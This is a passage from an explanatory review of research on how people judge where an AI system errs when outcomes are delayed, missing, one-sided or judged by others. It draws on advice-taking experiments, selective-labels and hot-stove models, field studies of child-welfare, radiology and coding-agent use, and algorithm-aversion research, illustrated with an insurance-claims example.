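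To test the idea, Pescetelli and Yeung asked 46 people to judge which of two boxes contained more dots. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 71% of the time. After giving a first answer, each participant heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers and could then revise the answer. Two advisers were right on 80% of trials and two on 60%. In each pair, one said "I'm sure" only when right, while the other's stated confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

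Participants gave higher competence ratings to advisers who were more accurate and to those whose confidence was a reliable sign of whether they were right. The researchers detected no effect of feedback on either preference. However, each group had only 23 people, and neither preference was clear when the group without feedback was analyzed alone (p = 0.07 for accuracy and 0.05 for confidence). The experiment makes it plausible that people can learn without seeing outcomes, but doesn't show that they learn as well as when they see them.

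The advisers' stated confidence could have helped participants judge them, because participants could compare it with how often they and the adviser agreed. A participant who is right 71% of the time will agree with 71% of the "I'm sure" answers from an adviser who is sure only when right. Agreement falls to 62% for an equally accurate adviser whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right. Jones and colleagues also describe the finding as trust in advisers who are confident when they agree with you. Users could come to trust an AI with accurate confidence scores in the same way.

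Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, tested the idea with AI. In three experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk predicted whether someone who had been on a speed date wanted to see the other person again. They read about the couple and made a prediction, then saw the model's prediction and could change their own. In the first experiment, workers judged 30 cases and were not shown any outcomes. The first 20 were cases on which an earlier group had been confident and mostly unanimous, though not always right. The model matched that group's majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the condition. How often it matched the majority affected how much workers followed it on the last ten cases.

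In the second experiment, workers learned the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, either 50% or 80%, before starting the last ten. Their reliance then depended mostly on this figure, and their agreement with the model no longer mattered much. That is sensible for judging the model as a whole, but Lu and Yin point out that people may overlook what they could still learn from agreement. A handler who hears that the AI is 96.1% accurate might stop paying attention to the handwritten claims on which she and the AI disagree.

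The third experiment varied workers' confidence when they agreed and disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance if workers had mostly agreed with the model on cases they were sure of, but made no difference if they had mostly agreed with it on cases they were unsure of. People therefore don't simply add up agreements weighted by confidence, because then a confident disagreement would always count against the model.

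The effect of agreement doesn't appear in every study. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked 493 people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. On ten hard cases, the researchers arranged for the AI to match a participant's first prediction nine times, five times or once. The level of agreement had little influence on how far participants followed the AI later. But when participants saw no outcomes, more agreement made them more confident in their predictions. This is worrying because a prediction can be wrong even when the AI agrees with it.

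The agreement-in-confidence heuristic predicts a weak effect on hard cases, where people are unsure. But participants were fairly confident even on the hard cases, rating their confidence at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.9 on the easy ones. The instructions may matter more, because Fogliato and colleagues had told everyone that the AI's probabilities were well calibrated, and in Lu and Yin's second experiment information about performance largely replaced agreement as a guide.

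### Answers that are plainly wrong

A user can sometimes recognise a bad answer without knowing the right one. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people form opinions of advisers quickly and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. In the part of this work that Jones and colleagues discuss, people guessed the years of historical events and received advice as a best guess and a range. They learned which advisers were better without being told the correct years.

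Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three ways in which people could judge an adviser without being shown the right answer. If the adviser is estimating when the United States constitution was signed, a range from 1100 to 2020 shows that the adviser has little idea. A guess of 1450 is absurd to anyone who knows roughly when the country was founded. A guess of 1778, which is nine years out, may fit with something the person half remembers and so make the adviser seem more credible.

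LLMs also sometimes reveal that the answer they are defending is false. One of Jones and colleagues' questions was about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would reach half of its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When the researchers told the LLM to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Over the four experiments, however, LLMs conceded in only 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a false answer.

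Users can learn something about where an AI fails from its implausible answers, because each one belongs to a particular case. A claims handler who sees the AI approve €90,000 for a dental check-up knows at once that it can misread amounts. But from such answers the handler learns only about errors they can recognise, which are the ones most likely to be caught anyway. They don't notice an error that looks reasonable, such as a 3 read as an 8 in a two-figure amount.

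### Why agreement misleads about location

Users who judge an AI by how often it agrees with them can get a fair idea of its overall accuracy and still be wrong about where it fails. Suppose a handler at the insurer can only pay or refuse each claim, and decides before seeing the AI's recommendation. The handler feels sure each time and never learns the outcome. The handler has trouble with much of the same handwriting as the AI, and has also misunderstood a recent rule about physiotherapy. The table shows what happens on 100 claims of each kind.

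| Claims | Both right | Only handler right | Only AI right | Both wrong | AI's accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, ordinary | 96 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 98% | 96% |
| Handwritten | 58 | 8 | 2 | 32 | 60% | 90% |
| Printed, physiotherapy | 58 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 98% | 58% |

On handwritten claims, the handler and the AI make the same mistake 32 times, and each shared mistake looks like a success for the AI. The handler agrees with the AI 90% of the time, which is above the break-even accuracy of 80%, and so keeps accepting recommendations that are right only 60% of the time. On physiotherapy claims, 40 of the AI's right answers look like failures. The handler concludes that the AI is unreliable on these claims and overrides it, making 40 wrong decisions, compared with 2 if the handler had accepted every recommendation.

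The damage depends on how many errors the handler and the AI share. If this handler's mistakes on handwriting were unrelated to the AI's, they would agree on only 53% of handwritten claims, and the failure region would stand out. Shared errors are likely when developers train an AI on handlers' past decisions. Lu and Yin warn that people who don't know their own biases may rely too much on models that share them, and too little on models that would make up for them.

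Agreement can also rise while the AI stays the same. In the credit-rating research described earlier, participants' first guesses moved closer to the AI's predictions over time. A handler whose guesses shift in this way will see fewer disagreements and may think the AI has improved. A handler who accepts recommendations without first forming an opinion has nothing to compare them with.

### Why the older experiments found learning

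Jones and colleagues had expected students to learn something without feedback, as participants in the older experiments did. They offer three explanations for the difference.

The first explanation is that their questions had only two answers. With more options, two people who are both wrong will seldom give the same answer, so agreement is better evidence of accuracy. If a user is right 71% of the time, an adviser with 80% accuracy will agree with them more often than one with 60% accuracy. The difference is 8 percentage points with two options, and about 13 with ten if errors are spread evenly among the wrong answers. But the studies by Pescetelli and Yeung and by Lu and Yin also used two-way choices, so this can't be the whole explanation.

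Another possibility is that the LLM's fluent arguments hid its errors. The hints count against this, because they contained no arguments and students still didn't learn from them without feedback. Students were also better at resisting false answers in conversation than when given hints. But hints also lack reasoning that could expose a mistake, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluent arguments.

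The best explanation for the null result is that the design balanced how often the LLM agreed with students. Whether it was always right or always wrong, the LLM agreed with each student on exactly two of the first four questions, and the student had been confident about all four. Students who judged it by agreement would therefore have reached the same opinion in every group. Agreement would have been a poor guide even without this balancing, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. On such answers, an LLM that was always right would agree with people 55% of the time, compared with 45% for one that was always wrong. The null result therefore shows that students didn't learn from the quality of the arguments, but we can infer little from it about people whose confident answers are usually right.

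The number of cases probably matters too. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants heard each adviser 100 times, while the students had four conversations before the test. Four outcomes can be enough to reveal an adviser who is always wrong, but agreement is a much weaker signal. A user needs about 40 outcomes from each adviser to tell, with reasonable certainty, one who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. If the user is right 71% of the time and judges the advisers only by how often they agree with the user, that rises to about 280 cases from each.

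Part of the disagreement may also come from what the researchers measured. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, students without feedback rated how often the LLM had been wrong on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave 3.0 to the LLM that was always right and 4.0 to each of the other two, although they followed all three equally. The third experiment didn't reproduce this difference. If some students did suspect that the LLM was unreliable, researchers couldn't have detected this from the students' decisions alone.

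## Late, partial and one-sided outcomes in real deployments

Most workplaces fall between the experiments that showed users every outcome immediately and those that showed none. At the insurer, a customer may complain about a wrong decision months later, or never. A hospital finds out whether a patient came back, but not whether the patient would have come back without the extra care that the AI's warning prompted. Outcomes at work are missing or misleading in four main ways.

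| Outcome | Example | Effect on the user's tally |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives late | A loan defaults two years after approval | The tally describes the AI as it used to be |
| Has several causes | A patient stays well because a nurse phoned | A right warning counts as a failure |
| Appears only after some decisions | Nobody learns whether a rejected borrower would have repaid | Some cases never enter the tally |
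| Is itself a judgement | A senior colleague decides whether a claim was handled correctly | The colleague's mistakes enter the tally |

### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called a learning environment *kind* if its feedback is accurate and plentiful and links outcomes to the judgements behind them, and *wicked* if the feedback is poor, misleading or missing. He illustrated wicked environments with a New York doctor of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. The doctor felt patients' tongues and predicted typhoid. He was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next, so more experience could only make him more confident.

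Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact. They compare the cases a person learns from with the cases to which the person later applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match or differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically. They illustrate the mismatches with a manager who uses a test to choose job applicants:

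- The manager never sees how people with low scores would have performed, because nobody hired them.
- The strongest students stop applying, and the manager doesn't notice that the applicants have changed.
- New employees get excellent mentors, so they perform better than their test scores alone would predict.
- The manager judges by appearance, which has nothing to do with performance.

Users of AI systems face similar mismatches. A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected borrower would have repaid, just as nobody learns how the applicant with a low score would have done. A model update changes the cases on which the AI fails without the user noticing. A nurse's phone call, like the mentors' help, changes the predicted outcome.

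Learning can be hard even in a kind environment. Workers in the assembly-line game barely improved when Marvin also made errors outside the failure region, although those errors were random and the environment was therefore kind. Hogarth and colleagues note that people may predict less well in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. Seeing more outcomes eventually overcomes random noise but may not correct a systematic mismatch. A handler who learns of errors only through customer complaints will know no more about the other errors after a thousand complaints. Even a user who knows that cases are missing may be unable to correct for them, since Hogarth and colleagues find it unclear how anyone should.

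### Outcomes that come late

Delay alone doesn't make an environment wicked by this definition, because late outcomes may still come from the right cases. But it can make even a user with a perfect memory lose more money. The handler described earlier needed 100 claims on average to learn that the AI's reading of handwriting was below break-even, and lost 20 cents over those claims. Suppose this handler processes 40 claims a day and learns each outcome after 30 working days. Another 1,200 claims arrive during that delay, 60 of them handwritten. The handler accepts the AI's recommendations on those too, and the loss grows to 260 cents.

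If the developer also replaces the model, late outcomes can be out of date when they arrive. With a six-month delay and a new model every four months, users only ever see outcomes for models that are no longer in use. They may then correctly learn where an old model failed, even though the current model no longer fails there.

Experiments that delay outcomes in AI-assisted decisions are rare, partly because so few studies show outcomes at all. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI. Only ten included conditions with outcome feedback, and none varied whether participants received it. Relative to the better of the two alone, people and AI together did somewhat better in studies with feedback than in studies without, but the 95% interval for the difference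 just included zero. The studies also differed in other ways, so this comparison can't show that feedback caused the improvement. It also doesn't test how quickly feedback has to come.

The closest experiment is in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), which analysed six games of a simulated naval battle from each of 26 people. Players had five aircraft and up to seven minutes, and decided once a minute how many to launch. One AI adviser recommended how many to use for defence, and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players saw a score at the end of the game, after a series of decisions that affected each other.

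Players generally scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. A player with a bad score therefore had good reason to stop following that adviser. Among players who kept the same overall strategy between games, many instead delayed their attack after a bad game, although attack timing affected the score less. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that delayed outcomes led players to change the wrong decision and blame the wrong adviser.

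The experiment can't show that the delay caused the mistake, because every player had the same delay. A comparison group that saw the effect of each decision might have made the same mistake. Players could also watch a running score, so the feedback was only partly delayed. The researchers inferred blame from what players changed. After a loss, a player may have attacked later to keep aircraft in reserve, not because they blamed the attack adviser.

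### Delays of seconds and delays of weeks

Psychologists have varied the feedback delay, although only by seconds and without AI. In *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003), people learned to sort pictures of stripes into two categories. Some could use a simple rule, such as whether the stripes were wide, while others had to combine the stripes' width and tilt in a way that is hard to put into words. Feedback came after half a second or after 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds.

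The longer delays made no difference to people learning a simple rule, but they reduced accuracy on the categories that were hard to describe, because more people fell back on simple rules that didn't fit. The cases an AI gets wrong also form a category. "Handwritten" is a simple rule, but a handler's feeling that the AI tends to make mistakes on a certain mixture of layout, amounts and dates may be more like the hard-to-describe categories, which were based on the width and tilt of stripes.

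Maddox and colleagues explain the result by two learning systems. One tests a rule held in memory, so it can learn from delayed feedback. The other gradually strengthens the link between what a person sees and how they respond. According to *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning* (Valentin, Maddox and Ashby, 2014), this second system depends on dopamine arriving while the brain's response to the picture is still active. In their account, it learns best when feedback comes after about half a second and learns little when feedback comes after 2.5 seconds.

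Other researchers dispute that interpretation. During the delay, the 2003 experiment showed participants another pattern, called a mask, to stop them from picturing the original. *The effect of feedback delay and feedback type on perceptual category learning* (Dunn, Newell and Kalish, 2012) repeated the finding with a mask that resembled the original patterns, but with a less similar mask, delay no longer affected the two kinds of category differently. *反馈延迟与掩蔽类型对知觉类别学习的影响*, a Chinese study of delays of half a second and three seconds, found the same. Valentin and colleagues reply that in Dunn's experiments the delay still harmed learning with the less similar mask, but by 10% instead of 20%. If so, some of the harm to learning in the 2003 experiment came from what people saw while they waited.

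A related dispute concerns feedback given in batches. Smith, Boomer and colleagues, in *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, found that giving participants feedback only after each block of trials prevented them from learning categories that were hard to describe, but not simple rules. Critics replied that the simple rule used one feature and the other categories used two, so deferring feedback may have done more harm there because the task was harder. Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, tested both views, with feedback after every six pictures. Deferring feedback lowered accuracy over the last 100 of 600 trials from 82% to 71% for the categories that were hard to describe, but only from 85% to 84% for the one-feature rule.

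Edmunds and colleagues compared those categories with a rule that also used two features. Delaying feedback did more harm to the hard-to-describe categories when the pictures were rectangles full of dots, but harmed both about equally when they were simple lines. Neither side's theory easily explains this difference. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delay also made people worse at applying rules when they had a lot to keep in mind.

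The batched feedback also didn't show participants which answers were wrong. They heard first a high tone for each right answer, then a low tone for each wrong one, so they knew only how many mistakes they had made. Edmunds and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of this missing detail from the effect of waiting. In many workplaces, feedback also comes late and without this detail. For example, a monthly report that the AI made six errors on a handler's claims gives the handler almost no help in finding them.

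These experiments don't show how much a delay of weeks matters. If the dopamine explanation is right, the critical time runs out within seconds, so waiting three weeks is no worse for that kind of learning than waiting ten seconds. People could still learn simple rules after a ten-second delay because they could keep the rule and their answer in mind, but nobody keeps a particular claim in mind for three weeks while handling 600 others. Learning from a late outcome then depends on whether the handler can recall what the claim looked like or look it up, which none of these experiments tested. At most, they suggest that workers should find it easier to learn from late outcomes about failure regions they can name than about those they recognise by feel.

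### Several causes, and truth by judgement

Even when users see an outcome, they may learn little from it about the AI's accuracy, because acting on a warning can change what happens. Suppose a hospital's AI warns that 100 patients will be readmitted, and 90 of them would be if nobody intervened. Nurses phone all 100 and prevent half of those readmissions, so 45 patients return. A doctor who judges the warnings by these outcomes will think the AI was right 45% of the time rather than 90%, and the more readmissions the nurses prevent, the less accurate the AI will seem.

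Outcomes can also mislead when tasks differ in difficulty, as in Parakh and Feigh's game. Players had poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the others. Scores tended to be positive in the easy games and negative in the hardest, so a player who judged the advisers by the final score would probably have preferred the poorly trained ones. To avoid this mistake, players had to compare games of similar difficulty, just as a doctor has to compare patients who got the same care.

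In other jobs, nobody ever learns the right answer, so the AI's recommendations are judged against a second opinion. If the insurer's senior reviewer checks every claim, is right 95% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the AI, then the AI will appear to be right on 93% of printed claims and 59% of handwritten ones. The failure region is still easy to see. Suppose instead that the reviewer makes the same mistake as the AI on half of the handwritten claims the AI gets wrong, and is right about every other claim. The AI then appears to be right on 80% of handwritten claims, which is the break-even accuracy. Whether a reviewer shares the AI's mistakes can therefore matter more than how many mistakes the reviewer makes.

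Sometimes the feedback users get is the AI's own prediction rather than the true answer. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people learned to recognise images of blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell. In the first phase, they saw the true cell type after each judgement. In the second, they saw an AI's prediction instead, and knew that the AI was about 94% accurate on similar images. Such feedback can help people improve their own judgements, but it can't show them where the AI fails, because it compares the AI's predictions only with themselves.

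### Outcomes that appear only after some decisions

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes one-sided outcomes in pretrial release decisions. If a judge releases a defendant, the court finds out whether they return for trial, but if the judge keeps them in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have returned. The records therefore contain outcomes, which machine-learning researchers call labels, only for the defendants the judge released. Analysts can't simply fill in the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, because the judge may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the file.

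An insurer that studies its own logs has the same problem. Suppose half of its handwritten claims are neat and half are messy, the AI is right on 80% of the neat ones and 40% of the messy ones, and nobody records neatness. A sensible handler accepts the AI's recommendations only on the neat claims. If the insurer learns outcomes only for accepted recommendations, the AI's logged accuracy on handwritten claims will be 80%. A manager could then conclude that the handler has no reason to override the AI on the remaining claims, although it is right on only 40% of them. Lakkaraju and colleagues partly get around this problem by comparing judges who release different shares of similar defendants, since the most lenient judges' decisions reveal the most outcomes.

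One-sided outcomes can mislead users themselves in a different way, because each decision affects what they learn next. Suppose the AI is right on 90% of dental claims and the break-even accuracy is 80%. The handler should then accept its recommendations on these claims, which earns 2 cents a claim on average. The handler starts with a prior of 0.85 and a prior strength of 4, follows the Beta–Bernoulli rule, and sees outcomes only after accepting.

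| First failure | Belief afterwards | Next decision |
|---|---|---|
| On the first claim | 3.4/5 = 0.68 | Override |
| On the second claim | 4.4/6 = 0.73 | Override |
| On the third claim | 5.4/7 = 0.77 | Override |
| On the fourth claim | 6.4/8 = 0.80 | Accept |

If the AI fails on any of the first three claims, the handler stops accepting its recommendations, sees no more outcomes, and so never revises their belief. The chance of this is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. Other handlers stop later, after two failures close together, and in total about 38% end up permanently overriding the AI on dental claims. Their arithmetic is correct, and so are their decisions given what they have seen. If they also saw outcomes after overriding, nearly all of them would eventually start accepting the AI's recommendations again.

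This is the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) show that anyone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will be biased against options that at first seem worse than they are. The bias runs in one direction because a handler who expects too much of the AI on handwritten claims keeps accepting its recommendations, sees the failures and changes course. If the handler expects too little of it on dental claims, they avoid its recommendations and don't get the feedback that would correct them.

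Slower learning gives some protection, as Denrell and March point out. With a prior strength of 20 instead of 4, only about 12% of handlers would give up on the AI for dental claims. But slower learners also stay longer with poor options. On handwritten claims, where the AI is right 60% of the time, the same change raises the number of outcomes the average handler needs to see before giving up on the AI from one to five.

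The effect can occur even if users don't stop accepting entirely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who choose the worse-looking option less often without abandoning it. Suppose a handler's first dental claim was a failure, and the handler then accepts only one dental claim in ten. On average, it takes six accepted claims to bring the belief back to 80%, so the handler's belief stays too low until about 60 dental claims have come in. At any moment, some handlers will be in this position, while those who had good luck at the start keep seeing plenty of outcomes.

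At the insurer, outcomes may well be one-sided in the opposite direction, appearing only when a handler overrides the AI. The bias then reverses, and too much trust goes uncorrected. Suppose a handler starts with a belief of 0.75 about handwritten claims and a prior strength of 4, and so begins by overriding the AI. If the AI was right on the first claim, the belief rises to 0.80, and the handler starts accepting its recommendations and stops seeing outcomes. This happens to 60% of handlers on the first claim and to about 64% eventually, although the AI's accuracy on these claims is below break-even. Handlers who start above 0.80 never see an outcome.

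An organisation should therefore find out which decisions keep users from seeing the outcome before it worries about the hot stove effect. Users will tend to reject good recommendations for too long if they see the outcome only when they accept, and to accept bad ones if they see it only when they override.

### Filling in what nobody saw

So far, we have assumed that people leave their tally unchanged when they don't see an outcome. They may instead remember the case as if the outcome they thought most likely had occurred, and count that. Elwin, Juslin, Olsson and Enkvist proposed this in 2007 and called it *constructivist coding*. *What is coded into memory in the absence of outcome feedback?* reports three judgement experiments, none involving AI, that support the idea. In some conditions, whether participants saw an outcome depended on their own decision, as it does for our handler.

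Filling in missing outcomes could undo the hot stove effect. After a failure on the first dental claim, the handler's belief is 0.68, so the handler still thinks the AI is more likely to be right than wrong on any dental claim. If the handler overrides the next three recommendations and counts each as a success for the AI, the belief rises to 6.4/8, or 0.80, and the handler starts accepting again without having learned anything.

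Counting silence as success makes things worse when users don't see the outcomes of the recommendations they accept. Suppose a handler with a prior of 0.90 and a prior strength of 10 accepts 50 handwritten claims, hears nothing, and counts 50 successes. The handler's belief that the AI is right about such claims rises to 59/60, or 98%, although the AI was wrong on about 20 of them. The imagined successes also reduce the effect of real evidence. If a customer then complains and reveals one of the errors, the belief falls only to 97%. Without the imagined successes, the same complaint would have lowered it from 90% to 82%.

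These calculations give an imagined outcome the same weight as a real one, which is probably too much. Whether trust rises or falls also depends on the user's starting belief. A user who thinks the AI is usually wrong on some type of case will assume that outcomes they don't see were failures, and will trust it even less.

### Evidence from the field

Field studies mostly record what users do, and the outcomes that users can see differ from one job to the next.

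In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

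Staff can't have learned this from outcomes in time, because the tool predicts events over the two years after a call, and harm to the child may never come to light if nobody investigates the report. But they had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, which may have been enough to recognise a wrong score. The study therefore shows that experienced people can catch individual errors when they have information of their own, but not that they knew which kinds of call the tool got wrong. The fault also didn't affect calls at random, so the affected calls may have differed in other ways.

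Radiologists also have their own reading to compare with the AI's. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed three departments of a large American hospital that used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the doctors' judgments and came with no explanation. Only the doctors diagnosing lung cancer regularly took the results into account, and they worked out how these related to their own conclusions. Doctors in the other two departments largely set the results aside.

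The outcomes available for these tasks are one-sided or absent. A biopsy can settle whether a suspicious spot is cancer, but patients whose scans look clear don't normally have one. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing an X-ray with reference images, so when a radiologist disagrees with the tool, no later result will show which was right. Ignoring the tool may have been reasonable, but it also gave the doctors little chance to learn which cases it was good at. The study wasn't designed to measure this.

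Programmers who use coding agents, AI systems that write and run code in many steps, get much faster feedback. They can see at once whether a program runs and passes its tests, although a hidden bug or security flaw may surface months later or not at all. Anthropic (2026) analysed how people use its own agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

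The figures are consistent with these programmers having learned where the agent fails and now checking only there, but there are other possible explanations. A user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt to correct anything, so interruptions would rise even if users had learned nothing about where errors occur. People who reach 750 sessions are also those for whom the agent worked well enough to keep using, and they may have trusted it more from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know whether experienced users interrupt mainly when the agent is about to make a mistake. They would also have to look for the mistakes that nobody interrupted, including bugs that passed every test.

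## How a few memorable errors distort users' estimates

Users remember some outcomes better than others. A claims handler who sees the AI approve €90,000 for a dental check-up may remember it for months, but forget the ordinary claims it got right that day. The handler may then come to believe that the AI fails more often than it does, or that it fails on kinds of claim where it is reliable. Most researchers have measured only users' overall view of the AI, which can't show whether users expect errors on the wrong kinds of case. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on mental models in human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

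### What a misplaced failure region costs

In the insurance example, 95 of every 100 claims are printed and five are handwritten. Accepting the AI's recommendation earns 3.6 cents on average for each printed claim and loses 4 cents for each handwritten one. Suppose ten of the printed claims are dental claims, on which the AI is as accurate as on other printed claims.

| Claims on which the handler overrides the AI | Earnings per 100 claims | Loss compared with the best rule |
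|---|---|---|
| Handwritten only (best rule) | 342 cents | 0 |
| None | 322 cents | 20 cents |
| Handwritten and printed dental | 306 cents | 36 cents |
| Printed dental only | 286 cents | 56 cents |
| All | 0 cents | 342 cents |
| Printed only | −20 cents | 362 cents |

A handler who knows about the AI's problem with handwriting, but overrides it on every printed claim after one absurd error, loses 342 cents. That is about 17 times the 20 cents lost by a handler who never notices the handwriting problem. At 40 claims a day, a handler who overrides the AI on all printed claims loses as much in two and a half days as one who misses the handwriting problem loses in two months.

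Which mistake is more expensive depends on the cost of a wrongly accepted claim. If that cost were 160 cents instead of 16, ignoring the handwritten region would lose 308 cents per 100 claims, while overriding the AI on all printed claims would forgo only 68. When errors are very expensive, users lose less money by being too afraid of the AI than by overlooking where it fails.

New users are far more exposed to this distortion because an absurd error needs much less weight in their minds to cause such a retreat. Suppose a new handler has a prior of 0.90 with a prior strength of 10, and the AI fails on the first printed claim. The handler's belief about printed claims drops below the break-even accuracy of 80% if that error counts as more than 1.25 ordinary errors. A handler who has already seen the AI succeed on 186 of 190 printed claims would have to count the next error as 44 ordinary ones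 for the same drop.

Forgetting dull errors can also do harm. In the earlier example of two tallies, four failures on ten handwritten claims lowered the belief to 15/20, or 0.75. If three of those failures were small misread amounts that the handler soon forgot, the belief would be 15/17, or 0.88, and the handler would keep accepting handwritten claims.

### Turning away from an algorithm that has erred

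In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave that name to people's tendency to prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acting as university admissions officers used eight facts, such as test scores and essay quality, to predict how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions.

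The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the true results, a third did both, and the last did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts about ten new students or for the model's, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own forecasts only $1.38. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce their willingness to bet on themselves. The pattern was the same when people chose between the model and another participant, and when they ranked American states by airline passengers, where the model's average error was about half of theirs. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets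 of forecasts had seen the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it.

People's estimates in the first study suggest that the errors had not made them too pessimistic about the model. The actual shares in the table are calculated from the average bonuses.

| Forecasts within 5 percentiles | Estimate, no results seen | Estimate, both sets of results seen | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
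| Model's | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant's own | 37% | 32% | 14% |

Seeing errors moved people's estimates of the model towards the truth, but they still thought it was about twice as accurate as it was. On average they also still rated it above themselves. Their mistake was in choosing which forecaster to use, as most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In the larger airline experiment, whether seeing results improved people's estimates depended on the measure. People who had seen both sets of results expected the model to rank 16 of 50 states perfectly, compared with 30 for people who had seen neither, and the true number was 6. But they also put its average error at 6.5 places, compared with 5.1 for people who had seen neither. The actual error was about 4.3, so on this measure seeing the results made people's estimates less accurate.

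These studies measured only what people thought of the model as a whole. Participants had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, or for a single state they hadn't yet seen. Someone who noticed that the model misjudged students with unusual careers couldn't have overridden it for just those students.

The effect has limits. In the first airline experiment, with 410 people, the difference among those who had seen the model perform better could have been chance (p = 0.11). The difference was clear in a repetition with 1,036 people, which Dietvorst and colleagues say they ran partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three later studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019)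 reports that people preferred algorithmic to human judgement, and links the aversion to seeing an algorithm err. Experience can also raise reliance. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments followed an LLM more readily once they had seen it be right four times in a row.

### Errors on cases that people find easy

The €90,000 check-up is memorable partly because almost no one would approve it. In older experiments, people searched for targets on a screen with an automated aid that missed some of them, either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Misses on easy trials undermined trust in the aid.

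Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, proposed and tested an explanation for this distortion. They suggest that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for a person, a habit they call *human projection*. A person who fails an easy problem is probably weak at the subject, so someone who projects will conclude the same about an AI that fails one.

The study used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from international school tests and measured each problem's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 (August 2023 version) was right on 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for people. Its accuracy was about the same on problems people found easy and problems they found hard. Yet 911 participants expected it to be right on about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They misjudged where the AI fails before seeing any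 outcomes.

The researchers then showed participants how ChatGPT had done on one other problem and asked again about a hard one. A failure on an easy problem lowered the estimate by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard problem. Difficulty mattered more after successes. A success on a hard problem raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one. Because the second question always concerned a hard problem, the test can't show whether a failure on an easy problem lowered participants' estimates for other easy problems.

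Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. It picks from prepared answers that people have checked, so its typical error is a good answer to the wrong question. The 905 participants, who were parents or hoped to become parents, each read three useful answers and then two useless ones. The useless answers were equally unhelpful in both groups, but one group saw mistakes that were easier to understand. For a question about which car seat to buy, that group might see an answer about where in the car to install one, while the other might see an answer about brands of baby food.

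The stranger mistakes lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% and 3.3% had used it, only about 6 and 15 people. The experiment measured trust in the chatbot as a whole, not which questions parents expected it to misunderstand.

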